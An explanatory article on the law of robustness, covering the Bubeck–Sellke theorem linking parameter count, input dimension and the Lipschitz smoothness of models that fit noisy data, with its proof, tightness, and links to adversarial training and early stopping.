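# The law of robustness: why fitting noisy data smoothly takes more parameters

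## Background: noisy data, smooth functions and model size

The law of robustness is a family of theorems about machine learning models that fit noisy data. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Matching n examples takes roughly n parameters. Matching them with a smooth function, one whose output changes only gradually as the input changes, takes roughly d times as many, where d is the dimension of an input (for an image, the number of pixel values). Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers most neural networks.

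Smoothness matters because small, deliberate changes to an input often alter a neural network's answer, and a smooth function's output is harder to change this way. If smoothness requires more parameters, some networks may be vulnerable because they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke raised that possibility for image classifiers, but called their discussion of real data highly speculative.

### Equations, unknowns and the size of neural networks

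Suppose the training data consist of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a list of d numbers and yᵢ, the label, is a single number. Fitting a model f with p parameters exactly to these data means solving n equations, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, in p unknowns. By the classical count, n equations need about n unknowns. For example, a line has two parameters and can pass through any two points with different horizontal positions, and a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n such points.

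The same count holds for neural networks, up to constants. A two-layer network adds up the outputs of m neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the d input coordinates and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron therefore has about d parameters, and the network about md. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, recall from earlier work that one neuron per d data points is enough to memorise arbitrary labels on random inputs, or about n parameters in total. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters that can produce any labels on any n distinct points.

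Practitioners use far more parameters than that. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. That is about 33 parameters per image. The network classified every training image correctly and 89% of the test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again, it still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of random guessing. The network could therefore memorise random labels, yet it did well on new images when the training labels were real.

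Classical statistics gives no reason to expect this. Its guarantees for new data apply when the class of possible models is small, or when training gives up some fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that those theorems remain true, but large networks do not meet their conditions. They also describe "double descent", in which test error falls as the model class grows, rises until the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Many researchers attribute the second fall to the training algorithm's tendency to find simple solutions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem yet connects an individual model's simplicity to its accuracy on new data.

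Bubeck and Sellke offer a different explanation for the extra parameters, which they call partial. Their theorem concerns the smoothness of a function that fits the training data and does not directly address how well that function predicts new labels.

### Training error, noise level and interpolation

The training error of f is the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels in the training data, (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². With labels 1, −1 and 1 and predictions 0.8, −0.5 and 0, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.25 and 1, so the training error is 0.43.

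Labels are noisy when the input does not fully determine them. For example, suppose an annotator labels photographs of cats (+1) and dogs (−1) and mislabels each with probability 0.1. A cat photograph then has an average label of 0.8, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The best possible prediction for it is 0.8, which still has an expected squared error of 0.36. The noise level σ² is this variance averaged over all inputs, σ² = E Var(y | x). It is 0.36 in this example and 1 when a fair coin decides the labels.

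A model interpolates the data when its training error is zero. In the example, it would have to output −1 on every mislabelled cat. Fitting below the noise level is a weaker condition, which only requires the training error to reach σ² − ε for some ε > 0. On a large sample, a model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs will have a training error near 0.36. If the training error is 0.26, so that ε = 0.1, the model has also matched some of the annotator's mistakes. Matching them doesn't help on new photographs, where the annotator makes different mistakes and the expected error is still at least 0.36.

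### The Lipschitz constant and the radius it guarantees

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f) or L, is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of points:

Lip(f) = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The function 3t has Lipschitz constant 3. A linear function w·x has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖, because its output changes fastest along the direction of w. The square root has none on the interval from 0 to 1, since its graph becomes vertical at 0. As the definition takes the largest ratio, a single steep spot is enough to give a function that is flat everywhere else a large constant.

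Now let f be the score of a two-class classifier that answers "cat" when f(x) is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Take any point x′ where the answer differs from the answer at x. The scores at x and x′ have opposite signs, or f(x′) is zero, so

|f(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖, and therefore ‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x)| / L.

No change to the input smaller than |f(x)|/L can alter the answer. For example, a score of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantee that the answer stays the same within a radius of 0.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that with more than two classes, the radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L.

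The guarantee covers only the stability of the prediction, so a classifier that is wrong at x stays wrong throughout the radius. The guaranteed radius can also be much smaller than the true one, because f may be steep far from x but nearly flat around it. L means little until the scale of the scores is fixed, because multiplying f by 100 multiplies both |f(x)| and L by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged.

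Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary trained network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is usually far too high to certify a useful radius. Some researchers avoid this problem by building networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters.

### Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust accuracy

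An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err, although a person would see no relevant difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and found such a change for every image they tried in every network they studied. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, a change with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

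Adversarial training is the most common defence against adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generated these examples with little computation and added them to the training process. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put the method in its now standard form as a problem with two nested steps. The inner step looks for the perturbation, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the model's loss (its measure of error). The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Since the inner search is only approximate, a better search may still find perturbations that fool the trained model.

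Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly, both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of practical size, so researchers usually report accuracy under a strong standard attack. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, when each colour value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. This budget limits each coordinate separately, whereas the law of robustness uses Euclidean distance, so results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

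### Why a constant of order 1 is robust and one of order √d is not

Doubling the length of every input halves the Lipschitz constant L, so papers on the law use a fixed scale in which inputs have length about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. In the basic case, the inputs are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, or Gaussian vectors whose coordinates each have variance 1/d, and the labels are random signs. Bubeck and colleagues call such data "generic".

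Random points in many dimensions lie far apart. For two points of length 1, ‖x − x′‖² = 2 − 2 x·x′, and if the points are random and independent, x·x′ typically has size 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and 1/√d is about 0.018. Nearly all pairs of random points in 3,072 dimensions are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Bubeck and Sellke need only the weaker fact that, with probability exponentially close to 1 in d, all n points are at least distance 1 apart, as long as n grows no faster than some fixed power of d.

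This distance puts a lower bound on L. If two points 1.41 apart carry the labels +1 and −1, any function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance, so L is at least 1.41. Bubeck and colleagues show that a constant L is also achievable with one ReLU neuron per data point. The neuron for xᵢ outputs 10 yᵢ · max(xᵢ·x − 0.9, 0), which equals yᵢ at xᵢ and is zero outside a small cap of the sphere around xᵢ. The caps do not overlap, so the sum of all n neurons fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant on the sphere is at most 10 in every dimension. An L bounded by a constant in this way is "of order 1". It counts as robust because the function keeps the correct sign within a distance of at least 0.1 from each training point, about 7% of the distance to that point's neighbours.

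At the other extreme is a model with a single linear neuron, f(x) = w·x. When n is a small fixed fraction of d, the shortest w that fits all n labels exactly has length of order √n, and so of order √d. For a linear function, the distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |f(x)|/‖w‖. At d = 3,072, a w of length √d ≈ 55 puts every training point within 0.018 of the boundary. The typical distance to another training point is almost eighty times larger, and this ratio grows with d.

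The same example shows why random and deliberate changes have different effects. A step of length 0.018 along w changes the output by 1, enough to bring a training point to the boundary. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the output by only about 0.018, because in 3,072 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w. A function with L of order √d can therefore look stable under random noise even though a tiny change in the right direction alters its output substantially.

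Bubeck and colleagues saw the same two regimes in networks trained on generic data. They used the largest gradient over a set of random points as a proxy for the Lipschitz constant. With n neurons, this gradient stayed roughly constant as d increased. With only 10n/d neurons, about ten times the minimum for memorising the labels, it grew roughly in proportion to √d.

### Origin of the law

Those experiments accompanied a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, proposed in September 2020, that two-layer networks fitting generic data cannot escape the trade-off between the number of neurons and the Lipschitz constant. They proved it in special cases. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved the general theorem, a lower bound on L of order √(nd/p) for models with p parameters of bounded size, and received an Outstanding Paper Award for it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Because the theorem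 requires bounded parameters, it left the original conjecture open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) has since proved the conjecture for ReLU and similar networks, up to a logarithmic factor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) weakens several assumptions of the general theorem, including the requirement that the training examples be independent.

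## The law of robustness: statement, proof and tightness

Take a class of functions with p parameters, and draw n noisy examples whose inputs have d dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every function f in the class that fits these examples ε below the noise level σ² satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The factor 1/σ comes from the journal version of the theorem, which Bubeck and Sellke published in 2023. The conference version of 2021 has ε in place of ε/σ. The two agree when the labels are random signs, because σ is then 1.

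The bound falls as the model grows. It is of order √d with p = n parameters and of order 1 with p = nd. Between these sizes, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound. Training error cannot be negative, so ε is at most σ² and the factor ε/σ is at most σ, which it reaches when the model interpolates. For the annotator who mislabels one photograph in ten, σ is 0.6, so the factor is 0.6 if the model interpolates and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 if its training error is 0.26.

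### The formal statement

The conference version concerns independent pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from a single distribution, with labels between −1 and 1. Fix a margin ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Sellke assume the following:

1. A vector w of p real parameters determines each function f_w in the class. The parameter vectors lie in a set of diameter at most W, and moving w by a distance t changes the function's output by at most J·t at any input.
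2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c. This means that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). A mixture of r such distributions is also allowed, provided that 9⁴ r log(8r/δ) ≤ nε².
3. The noise level σ² is greater than zero.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every f_w with training error at most σ² − ε satisfies

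Lip(f_w) ≥ (ε / (2⁹√c)) · √( nd / (p log(60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) ).

For Gaussian inputs whose coordinates have variance 1/d, c is 1. The theorem assumes noise because, without it, even a small class may contain a smooth, accurate solution, and then no lower bound could hold. The bound depends on W and J, the limits on the parameters, only through a logarithm.

The statement requires choosing the class before drawing the data. The conclusion then holds for all functions in the class at once. If p is too small, no training algorithm can find a smooth function in the class that fits the data, because the class contains none.

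### The short proof for random signs

Bubeck and Sellke introduce their argument with the simplest case, in which the labels are fair coin flips, +1 or −1, and f must match every label exactly. The argument first considers a single function f, chosen before the data, with Lipschitz constant L. If the average of f over the input distribution is at most 0, then f must be at least 1 above its average at every point labelled +1. By isoperimetry, f is that far above its average at a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). If the average is at least 0, then f must be at least 1 below it at every point labelled −1, and the same bound applies.

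With d = 784 and c = 1, this probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for a function with L = 1, and about 4% for L = 10. For L = 28, which is √d, the formula gives a number above 1, so it imposes no restriction.

About half of the n points carry the sign that f finds hard to reach, and the points are independent, so their probabilities multiply. As long as L is well below √d, the chance that f fits all the data is at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent. In a class of N such functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large, or

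exp(log N − nd/L²).

The probability that any of N functions with Lipschitz constant L fits the noisy data is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/log N). A model with p parameters behaves much like a finite class in which log N is proportional to p. For example, if each parameter can take 1,000 values, there are 1,000ᵖ functions, and log N is about 6.9p. Substituting p for log N gives the law, which is that L must be at least of order √(nd/p). Each data point lowers the log-probability that a given function fits by about d/L², and each parameter raises the log of the number of functions by a constant, so the two effects balance when p is about nd/L².

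The full proof has to deal with approximate fits, with labels that are only partly noise, and with parameters that vary continuously.

### Step 1: a fit below the noise level correlates with the noise

Let g(x) = E[y | x] be the best prediction at x, and let zᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ) be the noise in the i-th label. For a cat photograph in the annotator example, g is 0.8, so the noise is 0.2 when the annotator is right and −1.8 when the annotator is wrong. The noise averages zero at every input, and its average square over all inputs is σ².

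Let h = f − g be the difference between the model and the best prediction. Then f(xᵢ) − yᵢ = h(xᵢ) − zᵢ, and the training error expands to

(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ)² − (2/n) Σ zᵢh(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ zᵢ².

On a large sample, the last term is close to σ². The first is never negative, so the training error can fall well below σ² only if the middle term is large, which means that h correlates with the noise. Peter makes this precise by showing that if the last term is at least σ² − ε/4 and the training error is at most σ² − ε, then (1/n) Σ zᵢh(xᵢ) is at least 3ε/8.

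Part of this correlation could come from g, but (1/n) Σ zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero with high probability and doesn't depend on f. Allowing ε/8 for it leaves

(1/n) Σ zᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ ε/4.

In the annotator example, a model that outputs g everywhere has h = 0 and a training error near 0.36. Reducing the error to 0.26 requires a correlation of at least 0.05 between h and the noise. A model that interpolates has h(xᵢ) = zᵢ at every training point, so its correlation with the noise is also near 0.36.

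### Step 2: a fixed smooth function rarely correlates with the noise

Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. We can assume that its values lie between −1 and 1, because replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1 never moves f further from a label and never increases its Lipschitz constant.

Split f into its average E f and the deviation a(x) = f(x) − E f. The average contributes E f · (1/n) Σ zᵢ to the correlation, which is close to zero because the noise itself averages close to zero. If this part is at most ε/8, the deviation has to supply the rest:

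(1/n) Σ zᵢa(xᵢ) ≥ ε/8.

By isoperimetry, a(xᵢ) typically has size at most about L√(c/d). The noise is at most 2 in size and averages zero at every input, so the products zᵢa(xᵢ) also average zero. A sum of n independent terms of this kind grows like √n, and their mean therefore has typical size of order L√(c/(nd)) or less. Bubeck and Sellke bound the probability that it reaches ε/8 by

2 exp(−ε²nd / (9⁴cL²)).

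If we knew only that f takes values between −1 and 1, the same argument would give an exponent of order ε²n. Isoperimetry multiplies this exponent by d/L², which is how the dimension d enters the law. Shmalo's proof for two-layer networks uses the larger of the two exponents, so the estimate remains useful when L exceeds √d.

Weak noise improves the exponent further. Suppose, for simplicity, that the noise does not depend on the input. With z₁, …, zₙ fixed and only the inputs varying, the sum Σ zᵢa(xᵢ) has variance of order at most Σ zᵢ² · cL²/d, which is about nσ²cL²/d, so the exponent becomes of order ε²nd/(cL²σ²). This gives the factor 1/σ in the journal version.

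### Step 3: a union bound over a finite class

For a class of N functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L, add up the N probabilities from Step 2. Some function in the class fits below the noise level with probability at most

2N exp(−ε²nd / (9⁴cL²)),

plus a few terms that are exponentially small in nε². These extra terms cover samples in which the noise itself is unusual, because its average square is too small, it correlates with g, or its mean is too far from zero.

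None of these events involves f, so their probabilities are counted once, without the factor N. The proof would fail with that factor, because in the regime that matters p exceeds n and N is exponential in p, so N would outweigh any probability that is exponentially small only in n. This is why Step 2 separates the average E f from the deviation. For a mixture of r input distributions, the proof instead subtracts the average of f within each component. The noise must then average out in each component separately, which takes more data, so r appears in the sample-size condition.

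The sum is small unless L is at least of order ε√(nd/(c log N)), which is the law for finite classes.

### Step 4: a covering net for continuous parameters

A model with real parameters contains infinitely many functions, so the union bound does not apply to it directly. The proof instead uses a covering net, a finite set of functions such that every function in the class lies close to one of them.

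The net is a largest possible set of parameter vectors whose functions have Lipschitz constant at most L, with any two vectors more than η = ε/(16J) apart. Any other parameter vector whose function has Lipschitz constant at most L lies within η of one in the net, because otherwise it could be added. By the assumption on J, the two functions differ by at most ε/16 at every input. This changes the training error by at most ε/2, so if f fits ε below the noise level, its neighbour in the net still fits ε/2 below. The neighbour also has Lipschitz constant at most L, so Step 3 applies to it.

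We bound the size of the net by comparing volumes. Balls of radius η/2 around the chosen vectors do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius W + η/2. In p dimensions there are therefore at most (3W/η)ᵖ = (48WJ/ε)ᵖ balls, so the logarithm of the number of functions is at most p log(48WJ/ε). Substituting this bound for log N in Step 3 gives the theorem. A limit on the weights that grows like a fixed power of n or d adds only a logarithmic factor.

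### What the explicit constants give

The MNIST training set has n = 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784 and nd is about 47 million. √(nd/p) is then 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters, 6.9 for one with a million, and 1 for one with 47 million. If we ignore constants, the law suggests that a million-parameter model must be several times steeper than one with 47 million.

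Peter's version of the theorem makes it possible to compute what the proof guarantees. It has the same form as the original, with slightly different numbers. Let

Q = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ).

If nε² ≥ 2¹² log(16/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every fit ε below the noise level has

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/2⁹) · √(nd/(cQ)).

With δ = 0.01, the most generous choices for this formula are Gaussian inputs with c = 1, random-sign labels, exact interpolation with ε = 1, and W = J = 1, the smallest values Peter allows.

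| Parameters p | √(nd/p) | Guaranteed lower bound on Lip(f) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.028 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.007 |
| 10 million | 2.2 | 0.002 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The guarantee is about a thousand times smaller than √(nd/p), and more realistic values of W and J would lower it further. It is also weaker than the bound of 1.41 that follows from the distance between two random inputs with opposite labels. With these constants, the guarantee exceeds 1.41 only for models with 21 parameters or fewer, which could not realistically fit 60,000 random labels.

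The sample-size condition is also demanding. With δ = 0.01, nε² must be at least about 30,000, so 60,000 images are enough only for ε above 0.71. A margin of ε = 0.1 would require three million images.

A second result of Peter's shows that this weakness isn't specific to the example. If Q is at most nε²/1024, then with high probability no function in the class fits the data to an error ε below the noise level. Q must therefore be larger than nε²/1024 whenever such a fit is realistically possible. Putting this into the formula with c = 1 keeps the guarantee below √d/16, which is 1.75 at d = 784.

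The constants in the proof are not optimised, and its bounds are loose at every step. The theorem therefore shows how the required Lipschitz constant scales with n, d and p, but it cannot show that a particular network is too small to be robust.

### Functions that attain the bound

Bubeck and Sellke also constructed functions that match the bound up to constants and logarithms, so the scaling itself cannot be improved for function classes in general. The construction places one bump around each training point:

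f(x) = Σ yᵢ · b(‖x − xᵢ‖),

where b(0) = 1 and b falls to zero within a fixed distance. Generic training points lie at least distance 1 apart, so if b falls in a straight line and reaches zero at distance 1/2, the bumps do not overlap. The function then equals yᵢ at each xᵢ and has Lipschitz constant 2, whatever n and d are. Writing it down takes the d coordinates and the label of every training point, or n(d + 1) parameters. At that size the lower bound is of order 1 as well.

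The same construction works with fewer parameters if every input is first projected onto a fixed subspace of d′ dimensions and the bumps are placed there. This reduces the number of parameters to n(d′ + 1). It also shrinks the distances between random points by a factor of about √(d′/d), so the bumps must be narrower and therefore steeper by a factor of √(d/d′). Choosing d′ = p/n gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p), which matches the law's lower bound.

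With n = 60,000 and d = 784, for example, keeping 16 dimensions leaves about a million parameters. Typical distances shrink from 1.41 to 0.20, so the slopes grow sevenfold, close to the 6.9 in the table. The actual Lipschitz constant is larger, because the closest of the 1.8 billion pairs are several times closer together than a typical pair. This extra factor stays bounded as long as d′ is at least some multiple of log n, so the construction covers the range from p slightly above n up to nd.

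These functions store the training set, in full or in compressed form. Bubeck and colleagues similarly noted that, if their conjecture for two-layer networks holds, the trivial smooth interpolation is essentially the best available.

### Two-layer networks between the extremes

The bump functions are not standard neural networks, and a particular architecture might need more parameters than the law requires. Whether two-layer ReLU networks need more is partly open.

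The bound is attainable for large networks. The construction with one neuron per data point has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, and Shmalo gives another with two neurons per point and a constant below 5. Each pair of neurons outputs a value that goes from 0 to yᵢ as xᵢ·x increases from 3/4 to 1, and is zero elsewhere on the sphere.

Bubeck and colleagues handled networks of intermediate size by having each neuron fit several points. With m neurons, they divide the data into groups of n/m points that share a label. For each group, they take the shortest weight vector w with w·x = 1 at every point in the group, which has length at most √(2n/m). Since w is nearly perpendicular to all the other training points, the neuron 2 · max(w·x − 1/2, 0) equals 1 on its own group and 0 on the rest of the data. Each neuron alone has a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m), which matches the conjectured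 optimum. However, many neurons can be active at the same place on the sphere, where their slopes add up, and the proof only limits the total to order (n/m) log d. For n/m = 100, ignoring the logarithm, the construction guarantees a Lipschitz constant of order 100, while the lower bound is of order 10.

At the small end, with about n/d neurons, Bubeck and colleagues found a network that reaches order √(n/m). It replaces the ReLU with an even power, t^q, and uses the function Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)^q. This sum has n terms but can be rewritten with only about d^(q−1) neurons. The network fits the labels approximately, and n must be close to d^q, up to a logarithm. Shmalo notes that it remains open whether two-layer networks can attain order √(n/m), up to logarithms, over the whole range of m far below n.

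### The law as a generalisation bound

The same proof bounds how far a model's error on new data can differ from its training error. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its functions can match pure noise. Attach a random sign sᵢ to each of n random inputs, find the function in the class that correlates best with the signs, and average over many draws:

Rad = (1/n) · E max_f |Σ sᵢf(xᵢ)|.

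For N functions with values between −1 and 1, the standard bound on Rademacher complexity is of order √(log N / n). Bubeck and Sellke apply steps 2 and 3 with random signs in place of label noise. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, this gives a bound of order L√(c log N / (nd)), or 1/√n if that is larger. Isoperimetry thus reduces the standard bound by a factor of about √d/L.

A standard argument turns this into a guarantee for every function in the class at once. For any bounded loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the difference between training loss and expected loss on new data is, with high probability, at most of the same order. With p parameters, the bound is about L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 60,000, d = 784, p = 1 million and L = 1, the bound is about 0.15. Without isoperimetry, it is √(p/n) ≈ 4.1, which is useless for a loss that varies by about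 1.

A function that fits the data below the noise level has training error at most σ² − ε, but its expected squared error on new data is at least σ². The two errors therefore differ by at least ε. Since the difference is at most of order L√(p/(nd)), L must be at least of order ε√(nd/p), which is the law of robustness.

This derivation also limits what the guarantee can explain about large networks. The guarantee gives a small difference between training and test error for smooth models with p well below nd, which cannot fit the noise. For a smooth model with more than nd parameters that interpolates noisy labels, the difference is at least σ², and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

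The Rademacher argument extends the law from squared error to other losses, but it is awkward for models with several outputs, where the usual step from functions to losses fails. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, instead extended the original proof. They observed that this proof relies on one property of squared error, namely that the best prediction at x is the average label g(x). The losses with this property are essentially the Bregman divergences, which include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

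For each of these losses, the loss at a data point splits into the loss of the best prediction, a non-negative penalty for the distance between f(x) and g(x), and products of the noise with functions of x. Only one of these products depends on the values of f at the sampled inputs, and isoperimetry controls it as in Step 2. For a model with K outputs, the resulting bound is weaker by a factor of K. For squared error, Peter reduces this factor to √K. The general theorem of Das and colleagues also assumes a limit on how fast the derivative that defines the loss can change over the model's outputs. For cross-entropy, this means that predicted probabilities cannot come arbitrarily close to zero.

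### Why distillation does not escape the law

The law also applies to distillation, the practice of training a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. A teacher with more than nd parameters can fit the data smoothly, but a student with far fewer cannot, because the theorem covers every function in the student's class, however training arrives at it.

Suppose the labels are random signs, the teacher interpolates them, and the student's output stays within 0.5 of the teacher's at every training point. The student's training error is then at most 0.25, which is 0.75 below the noise level of 1. With 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, a student with a million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.75 × 6.9 ≈ 5, up to the constants and logarithms in the theorem, even if the teacher's constant is of order 1. Generating extra inputs and labelling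 them with the teacher does not help, because the student still has to match the original noisy labels. Pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, needs a more careful parameter count, because the choice of weights to delete depends on the data.

A small student model can stay smooth by not matching the teacher where the labels are noisy. Its training error is then no longer below the noise level, so the law does not restrict it.

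## What fitting below the noise level means

The law of robustness restricts only models that match part of the noise in their training labels. Whether it applies to a trained network depends on how noisy the labels are and how closely the network fits them. Neither is easy to measure on real data.

### Why the law needs noise

Suppose the labels follow a linear function exactly, y = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, and the class contains all linear functions of 784 inputs. Then w·x fits every label with 784 parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1, whether there are ten examples or 60,000. For 60,000 examples, √(nd/p) is 245. The theorem still holds, because σ² is zero and training error cannot be negative.

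Suppose we now randomly add or subtract 0.5 from each label, so that σ² = 0.25. With Gaussian inputs on the usual scale, the linear function with the smallest training error uses its 784 weights to fit a fraction d/n of the noise, about 1.3%, so its training error is ε = σ²d/n ≈ 0.003 below the noise level. Fitting that noise also moves the weights about σd/√n = 1.6 away from w. The expression in the law, (ε/σ)√(nd/p), equals σd/√n when p = d. Fitting only about 1% below the noise level therefore raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to about 1.9.

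Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law might hold without noise. A proof would have to account for how training algorithms behave, because the function class may contain a smooth perfect fit that training fails to find.

### What could count as noise in real data

Wrong labels are the most obvious source of noise, and a commonly cited estimate is that about 3.3% of examples in widely used datasets are mislabelled. If two classes are labelled +1 and −1 and each label is wrong with probability q, then σ² = 4q(1 − q). For a model that interpolates, the law is L ≥ σ√(nd/p), so the model needs about σ²nd parameters to have a Lipschitz constant of order 1. The table gives this number for a dataset the size of MNIST, leaving out constants and logarithms.

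| Share of wrong labels | σ² | σ²nd for n = 60,000, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random labels) | 1 | 47 million |
| 10% | 0.36 | 17 million |
| 3.3% | 0.13 | 6 million |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.9 million |

At an error rate of 3.3%, smooth interpolation still takes about 100 parameters per image, an eighth of the number needed for random labels. At this margin, the sample-size condition in Peter's version of the theorem requires about 1.9 million examples (with a failure probability of 1%).

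Only random labelling errors add to the noise level σ². If an annotator labels every wolf as a dog, the label is still a fixed function of the image, and a smooth function may fit it. Careful labelling lowers σ². For example, if three annotators each err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, and σ² falls from 0.36 to 0.11.

Ambiguous inputs are a second source of noise. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may receive either label even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that 2% of the inputs in a two-class problem are like this, with both labels equally likely, and that the rest are clear. Then σ², the label variance averaged over inputs, is 0.02. The theorem uses only this average, so it still applies, and σ²nd is about 940,000. That is d parameters for each of the 1,200 ambiguous images among the 60,000, and none for the clear ones.

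For real data, Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest reading σ² more loosely, as the difficult part of the task, measured by the error that reasonably good models make on new data. This is a couple of percent for MNIST. A hard image may have a label on which every expert agrees, so difficulty is not noise in the formal sense. But a modified law can hold without noise. Suppose every function in the class with Lipschitz constant at most L has an expected error of at least e on new data. Bubeck and Sellke's generalisation bound then implies that such a function can reach a training error of e − ε only if L is at least of order ε√(nd/p), which is the law with e in place of σ².

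It is difficult to establish e, the lowest error that any smooth function in the class can reach, because the test errors of trained models only measure what training has found so far. If the class contains a better smooth function, e is lower and the bound may disappear. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes a related assumption in its version of the law for classifiers, that even the most accurate classifier in the class makes errors on new data, either because the labels are noisy or because the class is too limited. The second reason becomes weaker as models grow, since a larger class is more likely to contain an accurate classifier.

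### Stopping at the noise level

Training usually lowers the error gradually, so it can stop before the error falls below σ². The law then gives no lower bound on L, whatever the model's size. Bubeck and Sellke mention this way to avoid the bound.

Stopping there does not guarantee a smooth model, however. A model whose training error equals σ² may have fit some of the noise and missed some of the predictable part of the labels, because the two effects can offset each other. Das and colleagues list the connection between early stopping and the law as an open problem.

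Since σ² is unknown for real data, practitioners usually stop training when the error on held-out examples starts to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how much early stopping helps in adversarial training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value and lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. The error on attacked test images was 43.2% shortly afterwards and rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. It also occurs when the attack is limited in Euclidean distance, the distance that the law uses. With a limit of 128/255, early stopping reduced the error on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4%.

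Similar losses appeared on three other image datasets, including ImageNet. Early stopping alone matched the gains of nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training, and Rice and colleagues found no other single remedy that did significantly better.

Bubeck and Sellke regard these experiments as confirmation that early stopping avoids the trade-off, but the evidence is indirect. Rice and colleagues measured errors on attacked test images, not Lipschitz constants, and robust test error need not be lowest when the training error crosses σ². Noise is also only one suspected cause of robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares attack budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and finds that robust overfitting is mild at 2 and more severe at larger budgets. This would fit a label-noise explanation. A larger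 change can move an image closer to another class while its label stays the same, so even a label that was correct for the original suits the altered image less well. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points instead to sharp loss landscapes, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply, and to the memorisation of non-robust examples.

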